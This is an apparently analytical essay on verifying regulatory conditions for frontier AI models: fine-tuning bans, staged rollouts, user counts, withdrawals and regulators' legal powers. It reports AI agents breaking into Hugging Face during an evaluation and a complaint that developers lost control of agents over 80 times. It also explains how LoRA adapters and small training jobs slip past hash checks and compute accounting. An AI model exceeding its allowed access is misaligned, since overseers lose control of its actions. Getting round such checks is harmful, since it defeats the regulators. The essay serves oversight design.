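OpenAI is closing fine-tuning on its own platform in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. In May, a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reported that the only models available were variants of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

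OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the change. It told developers in an email, quoted by the software vendor Tessl, that relying on prompts was now "cheaper and faster" and that fewer of them needed fine-tuning. OpenAI could reverse the decision if the economics change, so a regulator who wants fine-tuning to stay closed still needs a condition requiring it.

While OpenAI was closing its own fine-tuning service, its partner Microsoft was expanding one. On 30 May, Microsoft announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had reached "gated GA" on its Foundry platform, which appears to mean general availability for customers it approves. In February, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training those two models, and that Foundry was the only place to do so. Microsoft also supports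 some fine-tuned models after it retires their base models.

Public sources conflict on whether customers can fine-tune Google's newer models. In *Allowlist request*, a customer who could see only Gemini 2.5 models as available for tuning asked Google to add a project to the approved list for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reports that Google's documentation listed both 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash. StreamingMeme is a weak source, and its headline mentions a Pro model that the text does not. Both accounts could be right if Google documents the feature for everyone but enables it for one customer at a time.

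Amazon's cloud offers few closed models for fine-tuning. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own models, Meta's Llama and only one Anthropic model, the old Claude 3 Haiku. It did not list Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

### Why a refused training job proves little

"No customer can fine-tune this model" is a negative claim, and negative claims are harder to prove. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's AI governance programme, points out that a state can give a credible account of what a known team has done but has great difficulty showing that no other team exists. A company that promises not to offer fine-tuning faces the same difficulty.

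An inspector can at least submit a training job and see whether the service refuses it, but a single test could easily mislead. Under OpenAI's timetable, the company would have refused an inspector who opened an account in June 2026 and tried to train GPT-4.1, because the organisation was new to fine-tuning, while older customers went on training the same model. The inspector therefore needs a test account for every class of customer, including old accounts with a history of use. The inspector also has to repeat the test on every platform, because someone who tried only OpenAI's could have concluded that nobody was able to train GPT-5, when Microsoft's approved customers were.

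Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Three hundred refusals support a conclusion about the public accounts the inspector sampled, but not about a private arrangement with one large customer. OpenAI's notice covers "self-serve" fine-tuning and does not mention negotiated deals. On the same page, OpenAI invites customers who want to keep a model after its shutdown date to ask the sales team about dedicated capacity. This shows that a customer can sometimes negotiate access that the public interface no longer gives, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI sells private fine-tuning.

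The developer's own staff could also fine-tune the model for a customer, and the developer could then claim that no customer had fine-tuned anything. The inspector can't treat every training job as a breach, because staff train the model constantly to improve it. A condition might instead forbid any training that uses a customer's data or produces a version for one customer.

Finally, someone outside the company may hold a copy of the weights. For models with published weights, training on rented chips is already an ordinary product. AWS, for example, lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and eleven other models without managing any machines (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). For a closed model, the danger is that a partner, an employee or a thief has taken a copy elsewhere.

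A ban on fine-tuning also doesn't cover distillation, because training another model on the restricted model's answers doesn't change the restricted model's weights. A regulator who wants to prevent distillation needs a separate condition.

### A register, the logs and the people who would know

An inspector who can't prove that no other routes exist can still account for everything the company declares and then look for gaps. The inspector would start with a register of endpoints, listing each one's address, the company that operates it, the user tier, the fingerprint (hash) of the approved weights, and the classifiers and any adapter in use. Harack and colleagues describe a similar registry of models, which would also record who created each one, how it scored in tests, and how much computing went into it and the earlier models it came from.

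The register should include tuned models that customers already have, because OpenAI will keep running them after it ends new training jobs, until it retires the base models. The time between the two is only eight days for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which both retire on 14 January 2027, but it could be years for a recent model.

A register contains only what someone has entered, so the inspector needs records in which a secret training job would leave a trace. The log of access to the weights is more useful than the log of training jobs, because a training job has to read the weights. Suppose machines loaded a restricted model's weights 5,000 times in a month. The inspector might match 4,900 loads to servers on the register and 85 to the company's declared tests and training. The remaining 15 are few enough to trace each one to a person and a machine. A secret training job would probably also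 create a new file of weights and an invoice.

The company keeps these logs and could alter them, although sending the regulator a hash of each day's log would make later changes visible. Harack and colleagues suggest that the hardware could itself record the fingerprint of each model it loads and the time of loading. They are unsure whether anyone can secure such a record without relying on the secret key inside the chip.

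They also sketch a faster check, in which the inspector sends a chip a random problem that the chip can solve within about 50 milliseconds only if the approved model is already in its memory. Loading a model takes seconds at least, so a chip running something else would answer late. If the inspector challenged every chip at once, none could solve another's problem. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem, and a chip in a machine missing from the inspector's list would receive no challenge.

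Contracts can reveal arrangements that look like ordinary use in the machines' records. An inspector could read the agreements with the largest customers and every cloud partner, and look for payments that don't match anything on the price list. The cloud partners should make their own declarations, because OpenAI's timetable did not show what Microsoft was selling.

Interviews work best when the inspector already has the logs. The inspector could separately ask several engineers and salespeople who can copy the weights and when anyone last trained a version for a customer. If a salesperson remembers a custom model that appears in no log, the inspector has found either a mistake or a breach. But a fine-tuning job may need only two or three people, and if they agree on a story, interviews could miss the job because nobody else needs to know about it.

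### Why an adapter leaves the fingerprint unchanged

A model's fingerprint can match even if someone has fine-tuned the model. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, and therefore their hash, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them unchanged and trains a small adapter to use alongside them. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less training data, though full fine-tuning can produce better results.

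Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output is

Wx + BAx.

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, together they contain about 262,000 numbers, 1/256 as many. Training changes only A and B, so the file that contains W, which the regulator's hash covers, is exactly as it was on the day of approval.

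An adapter can still change the model's behaviour a great deal, because it contributes to the calculation at every layer where the company installs it. It is also easy to hide from a test. A server can keep one copy of the base weights with many adapters and choose between them based on the account that sends the request. The inspector's account would get the approved model, while a favoured customer would get a tuned one from the same server. The server could also pass the 50-millisecond challenge, because the approved weights are in its memory.

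The register could therefore state that an endpoint uses no adapters, and attestation could confirm that the approved program refuses to load any. Regenerating logged answers on a clean copy of the model would be a second check, although an adapter that changes the answers to only a few kinds of request would be hard to detect from a random sample. If the company merged the adapter into the main file by adding BA to W, the hash would no longer match.

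### Looking for the computing instead

Training uses computing power, so a regulator might hope to find a secret training run by measuring how much computing a data centre does. The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides the problem into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the company claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence.

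| Layer | How it works | Against a small fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Might detect it, once researchers solve the security problems |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with declared work | Might detect it, if the job's data cross a tap |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of computing | Would probably miss it |
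| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches confidentially | Few people would know |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Few people would have to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Uncertain, and awkward to use on a domestic company |

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. According to the working paper, determined cheats are likely to get round the hardware-based layers until there is substantial further research.

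With sensors, the inspector would use a method called compute accounting, which compares the work a company declares with the capacity of its data centre. In one version, the inspector calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and the inspector assumes a utilisation of 40%. If the company declares 3.4 × 10²³ operations for the day, the formula accounts for about 236,000 chip-hours and leaves nearly 4,000 unexplained.

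A small error in the 40% utilisation figure could explain that. If the true figure were 39%, the declared work would fill more than the entire day. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have arranged the work. Weather also matters, because cooling affects how fast chips can run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

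A fine-tuning job is far smaller than these errors. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model forwards, two to carry the error back through it, and two to work out how each weight should change. Consider a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and a customer who trains it on 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels. The job takes

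6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

At 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so all 10,000 together do 4 × 10¹⁸ and could finish the job in 15 seconds. Nobody would spread such a small job over the whole data centre, but 64 of the chips could do it in about 40 minutes.

In either case the job uses about 42 chip-hours, so more than 90 such jobs would fit in the 4,000 chip-hours that the inspector couldn't explain. Training an adapter would take about a third less computing, because it doesn't involve working out changes to the original weights. Removing a model's refusals may take far fewer than 100 million tokens, as Qi and colleagues' ten examples suggest.

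Compute accounting would therefore miss the breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for 60 days provide 2.9 million chip-hours, nearly 70,000 times what the fine-tuning job needs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a reporting scheme with a similar gap. Before giving a developer large-scale computing, cloud companies would check that it had notified the authorities, but at first only for large training runs.

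Harack and colleagues also address agreements between states and assume that each side will cheat whenever it expects to escape detection. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Fine-tuning is harder to govern because small changes take so little computing, and they consider full control nearly impossible once copies of the weights have spread widely.

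Their main answer is to control the weights instead of the computing. The company would keep every copy in a few places, either disconnected from outside networks or behind a digital perimeter that records what crosses it. An inspector would then have only a few places to watch, because a job of any size would have to run inside one of them or start with a copy leaving one.

They also consider models built to resist fine-tuning, so that changing one would take about as much computing as training it from scratch. Early experiments have had some success, but not yet against capable attackers. Such a model would also have drawbacks for a regulator, because users could not train away a fault they discovered later, and inspectors could not retrain a copy to find out whether it was hiding an ability.

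### Which parts an inspector can confirm

| Route | What an inspector can confirm directly | What rests on records and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own interface | It refuses training jobs from each kind of test account | Whether the company has made exceptions for particular customers |
| Cloud partners | Their public interfaces refuse the same jobs | Who has access to gated programmes, and on what terms |
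| Private contracts | Nothing from outside | Contracts, invoices and interviews with sales staff |
| Internal teams | Nothing from outside | Training and weight-access logs, and interviews with engineers |
| Tuned versions already in service | With attestation, that a registered endpoint runs the approved weights and no adapter | Whether the register lists every endpoint |
| Copies of the weights | Whether the developer has published them | Access logs, records of what left the perimeter, and the word of those who could have made a copy |

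A regulator can depend less on the last column by changing the condition. A ban on fine-tuning leaves the company to prove that none took place. The regulator could instead require every registered endpoint to serve only approved weights without an adapter, every load of those weights to match a declared purpose, and every copy to stay in a listed place. An inspector can check each requirement against something that exists. Failing any of them would be a breach, so an unexplained load would count as one even if nobody could show what it was for.

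The company could still keep an unlisted copy on an undeclared machine. Finding it would probably require a mistake in the records or someone willing to report it.

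## Checking a staged rollout

An inspector has to check a staged rollout again every time the company lets in more users. The inspector needs to confirm how many users each stage has and who they are, whether the company has produced the evidence required for the next stage, and whether it waited before moving on.

A checkable condition on a staged rollout would specify numbers and dates. It might allow 10,000 users for a month, set the test results that the company must reach, and forbid any more users until the regulator consents in writing. The ban on new users works like a hold point at a nuclear plant, but a company could break it without the regulator noticing, because an engineer can give a model to another million people by changing a setting.

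### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to US officials for about a month. Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure such models had adequate safeguards. TechCentral adds that officials hoped to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the tools spread widely. The Decoder reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick also warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

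The preview began on 26 June 2026 with about 20 companies, and OpenAI expected to add more the following week (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). On 7 July, OpenAI announced a public release for 9 July and said it was expanding the preview "globally" in the meantime (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). OpenAI gave no figure for the size of this expanded preview, which lasted about two days.

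Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions access through OpenAI's own programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but gives no number. If Bloomberg counted only Amazon's customers, the total could have been higher.

Some people also had access to the model before the preview began. On the day of the public release, one software company's chief executive wrote that he had been testing it "for months", and another described what happened "when we lost access", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This didn't necessarily break any agreement, because developers often give outside testers early access. But an inspector would need to know whether these testers were among the 20, and when OpenAI gave and withdrew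 their access.

The evidence required for a wider release is even harder to establish. OpenAI said that the government supported its plans "barring any concerns" in a further period of testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's CAISI ran those tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Neither side has published the tests, the changes, or the result that would have counted as a concern, so outsiders cannot judge whether the model met the standard.

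Kundu, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, could not establish what made a customer eligible. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system without published criteria or a right of appeal lets officials favour some companies over others. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in AsiaOne's report that appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out" without any law or process.

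An inspector could not say whether OpenAI had moved to the next stage too early, because accounts conflict on whether it needed permission. Axios' source described a "green light" from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Stan (2026) still calls GPT-5.6 the first leading US model cleared through a government access process, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. If the official is right, OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on 27 June without breaching anything. A dated letter of consent, like the ones Lutnick sent Anthropic, would have settled the question.

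OpenAI agreed to the preview but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman objected more narrowly, writing that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reports. A regulator could meet that objection by setting the size of each stage, publishing the criteria for joining, and letting the company choose the customers. An inspector could then check the customer list against the size and criteria, which was not possible with the GPT-5.6 preview.

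### The stages OpenAI set for Astra

OpenAI itself planned the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) classes Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient for release, based partly on jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

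| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the stages | The US government | OpenAI |
| First stage | About 20 companies, from 26 June | A "limited set" of organisations, from 3 September |
| Next stage | A wider preview of unknown size, from 7 July | Pro and Business customers, from 4 September |
| Wide release | 9 July | Plus subscribers, starting within days |
| Published test for moving on | None beyond the absence of "concerns" | None |

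The organisations in the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's rollout belonged to OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). One day later, the model began to reach Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports that it reached the $20 plan soon afterwards. Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" and wrote that OpenAI would start with Pro subscribers "as usual", according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*.

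That order follows price, and customers who pay more are not obviously less dangerous. OpenAI handled the riskiest uses separately, giving access for advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue. An inspector would want to check this second sequence most closely, but OpenAI did not publish the size of each group or the date it got access. A company that sets its own stages can also change them without breaking a promise.

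Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is decent evidence that the company's internal checks can delay a product. Outsiders could see that no public endpoint offered the model, but they could not test it against OpenAI's own safety standard.

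### Catching an early release

To find out whether a company has started the next stage of a rollout early, an inspector can keep ordinary accounts on every plan and have a computer try the restricted model from each account every hour. The inspector needs many accounts, because companies often switch a model on for a few users at a time. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* warned customers that they might not have the model yet even if their plan was eligible. If a company has let in 1% of subscribers early, three test accounts have about a 3% chance of including at least one with access, and 300 have a 95% chance.

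Testers also have to know where the model appears and under what name. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT listed Astra as "GPT-6 Pro", and only for the more expensive plans. Plus subscribers could find it under its own name, but only in Codex and a tool called ChatGPT Work. A tester who searched the chat menu for "Astra" would have concluded that OpenAI had not released it.

The inspector can't use test accounts to detect early access for one favoured customer, so needs the time of each account's first successful request from the company and its cloud partners. A computer can compare every account's time with the date of consent, so the inspector doesn't need to sample. The letter of consent should give an hour and a time zone, since a global release can begin on different dates in Washington and Tokyo.

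### Counting users

A limit on the size of a stage means little until the condition defines a user. Suppose a preview has 20 approved organisations. With invented but plausible figures, the same preview could have any of these sizes:

| What the company counts | Users |
|---|---|
| Approved organisations | 20 |
| Accounts | 60 |
| Employees who used the model this month | 9,000 |
| Employees with a login | 40,000 |
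| People using products built on the model | 500,000 |

If the condition allowed 10,000 users, the company would be keeping it under three of these definitions and breaking it under the other two.

European regulators have already faced this problem with online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies calculate their own figures and publish them at least every six months, and those near the threshold have a reason to undercount. The European Commission can ask how they calculated the figures and can also use other information.

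The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million of them should count. The EU's Digital Services Act covers Zalando's marketplace for outside sellers but not its own shop, and the company estimated the marketplace's share of users from its share of sales. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the argument because Zalando could not show which customers had seen the outside sellers' information. In effect, the company had to accept the higher count because it lacked the records to support a lower one, which is a useful rule for AI as well.

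AI companies can have similar disputes over which part of a service counts. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 41 million monthly users in the EU in the six months ending in March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months ending in September. These figures may leave out people who only asked ChatGPT questions it answered without searching.

People with two devices may count twice, and several people who share a login count once. The Digital Services Act allows companies to leave out bots when they count users, but an AI model's legitimate customers include software agents, and one employee may run hundreds of them. A stage should therefore limit the number of requests as well as the number of users.

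Averages can also hide a peak. A service with no users for five months and 60,000 in the sixth has a six-month average of 10,000. An average may be acceptable for deciding whether a platform is large, but a limit on a rollout should apply to the highest number of users on any day.

Under the EU's AI Act, when the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it considers the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market, among other factors. That impact is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU can use the model. Businesses are easier to count than people because they have registration numbers. But the count includes businesses that registered and never used the model, a bank with 50,000 staff counts as one user, and a firm that uses the model through another company's software may never register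 with the developer.

Adding up figures from several platforms can also overstate the total. If 14 organisations use a model through Amazon and 12 use it directly, the total could be anywhere from 14 to 26, depending on how many do both. The inspector needs the lists of organisations to work out the number.

An inspector can test whether a company's list of accounts is complete by opening accounts without telling the company and checking whether they appear on the list. If 5 of 50 such accounts are missing, the list probably omits about a tenth of all accounts of that kind.

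### What a stage can reveal

Releasing a model in stages is meant to reveal problems while few people have it. Whether it does depends on how rare the problems are. Suppose serious misuse occurs once per 100,000 users a month. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of cases.

| Users in a one-month stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
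|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

With 10,000 users, about nine months in ten would therefore pass without a case, but with a million users the same model would produce about ten cases a month. By the usual sampling rule, a month without a case among 10,000 users rules out only rates of about 3 in 10,000 or more. A model just below that rate would produce nearly 300 cases a month among a million users.

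Astra's first stage lasted about a day before OpenAI began to add Pro and Business customers. If the stage had 10,000 users, the chance of a case of rare misuse that day was about 0.3%. The stage may have helped OpenAI find faults in the service, but it could have provided almost no evidence about such misuse.

Early users also differ from later ones. A preview for trusted partners excludes most of the people the safeguards are meant to stop, so its misuse rate may be close to zero whatever the model can do. Trusted partners are better suited to testing whether legitimate users can work without being wrongly blocked too often, which OpenAI gave as one purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview. However, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. An inspector would have to exclude results from those versions when judging the version the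 public would get.

Longer stages help, though less than the formula implies. Someone who behaves well in the first month will probably behave well in the second, so observing 100,000 users for one month is more informative than observing 10,000 for ten, although the formula counts them equally. Waiting helps mainly because some harm takes time to discover. A company may not notice for weeks that someone has broken into its network, let alone that the intruder used a particular model. A regulator could therefore keep the number of users steady for a month after each stage before deciding on the next.

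With targeted testing, a company can estimate how often rare events will happen without waiting for them. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 attempts something seriously harmful each month, and the safeguards fail on 1 attempt in 100, so 1 user in 100,000 succeeds. A month with 10,000 users would probably include no successes but about ten attempts, and the company's classifiers would log most of them. Testers could meanwhile make several hundred attempts to estimate how often the safeguards fail. Multiplying the attempt rate by the failure rate gives an estimate of misuse in a wide release, although real attackers may be more skilled or persistent than the testers. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-5.6 throughout the preview, so it could have made this kind of estimate.

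Blocked attempts are near misses, and a regulator could require the company to report them. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

AI near misses also include a model's unauthorised actions. OpenAI deployed Astra with monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may have to review the action before the task continues. Each stop leaves a record that an inspector could read. But OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes stop legitimate work, so somebody has to separate the near misses from the false alarms.

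A regulator should not penalize a company for reporting more near misses. If the regulator halted a rollout whenever the count rose, the company would have a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. The regulator should use the reports to decide what to test next, and punish a company only for hiding near misses.

### Confirming a withdrawal

If a stage goes badly, the regulator may want the model withdrawn, and outsiders can check a withdrawal more easily than almost any other condition. After a complete withdrawal, every request should fail, so an inspector can use any customer's account, and a single genuine answer from the model proves a breach. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers all over the world saw their requests fail. A restriction on who may use the model is harder to check, because the inspector has to know who is allowed access and who isn't, and needs accounts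 in both groups.

The inspector should start testing before the withdrawal, because a failed request from an account that never had access is little evidence that the model was withdrawn. A computer could send a short request every five minutes to each endpoint, including those of the cloud partners, who may have to cut off access separately. The last successful request and the first failed one would show when access ended to within five minutes. The requests should continue for as long as the withdrawal lasts, since a temporary fault can also make them fail.

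Some services automatically pass a request for an unavailable model to another model, so a reply is not always evidence of a breach. The inspector has to check which model answered, using the record returned with the response or a comparison with a reference copy.

Like refused training jobs, failed requests can't rule out a private exception for one government agency or large customer. A partial withdrawal is also harder to check. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, so a failed request from anyone else no longer showed whether Anthropic was complying. The inspector needed the list of approved organisations and the account records.

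It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's staff are still using a model that customers can't reach, or whether the company has paused internal use of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says that it immediately paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. The pause didn't cause any customer's request to fail, so outsiders have only the company's statement that it happened. An inspector would need logs showing which machines loaded the model's weights and what those machines ran.

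Switching off a service also doesn't delete the model's weights. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back within three weeks only because it had kept a copy. If a regulator wanted the model permanently deleted, it could watch the company erase the listed copies, but it would struggle to show that no other copy existed, just as it would struggle to rule out secret fine-tuning. No one can take back the answers the model has already given, including any that another developer has used to train its own model.

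## Who does the checking and with what powers

OpenAI's logs would show whether it paused the internal use of its models, but the company doesn't have to hand them over just because someone asks. A regulator needs either a legal power to demand such records or somebody inside the company who can read them. In the second half of 2026, new European powers over AI developers took effect, California sued OpenAI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators access to their internal systems.

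### What the law lets a regulator demand

The European Commission has the broadest written powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission require a company to hand over the technical documents the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to judge its compliance. A request could cover a list of endpoints or a month of classifier settings. But the company selects the material, so the Commission still has to decide whether to believe it.

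Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model through a programming interface or other technical means, ask for source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can test for compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, but it can also test to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The request for information normally comes first, so a company will usually know that a test may follow.

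To check whether a biology classifier runs on every European endpoint, the AI Office can ask for the settings and then send requests through an interface the company provides. This test will miss a breach if that interface has the classifier but a large customer's does not. The AI Office should therefore also ask for the code that routes requests, and test from ordinary accounts without telling the company.

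None of these articles lets officials enter a company's offices or data centres. The Commission can make such visits to the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Without a similar power over AI developers, it can't go and look for a server that a company left off its list.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. A company facing such a demand can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This is the closest the Act comes to conditional approval. For example, if a company committed to running a biology classifier on every European endpoint, the Commission would have a specific condition to check.

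Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses to provide information, sends misleading answers or denies access to its model. A company therefore can't reduce the maximum fine it faces by openly withholding evidence, though it might still escape a fine if its false answers go undetected.

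A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agree to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and may get more requests for information.

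American state laws mostly require developers to produce documents. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to Kodama and Chen, the larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every quarter. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

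Under SB 53, each company writes the framework that the state will hold it to, so a company that words its promises vaguely leaves California little to check.

California's attorney general can subpoena evidence that a company has not volunteered. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has not confirmed that these reports describe 80 separate attacks.

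Bonta still argues that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. Even a company that answers a subpoena honestly can't list incidents it never noticed, so a regulator also needs a way to look for incidents itself.

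The US Commerce Department set the conditions on Mythos 5 in June. Under export-control law, it can demand records and issue subpoenas, and exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years. That law may not cover access to a model on a server, but Commerce can make the simpler threat of reimposing the controls, because Lutnick kept the right to reconsider his decision to lift them.

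| Power | What it can obtain | Live service or documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and answers from the company | Documents |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Access to the model, and source code | Live service, if the test interface matches what customers use |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | Documents |
| California attorney general's subpoena | Records and answers | Documents |
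| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Documents |
| US export-control law | Transaction records and answers to subpoenas | Documents |

A regulator can fill some of these gaps by making access to the live service a condition of approving a model.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators can see much more than a regulator that relies on documents. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had office space and company computers. CNA reports that they have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

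Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share the architecture when an assessment requires it. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on different projects.

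Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may object to a redaction publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR has also promised to describe the limits on its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The conflict is hard to avoid because details of how a company trains a model may be both valuable to a competitor and the best evidence of a risk.

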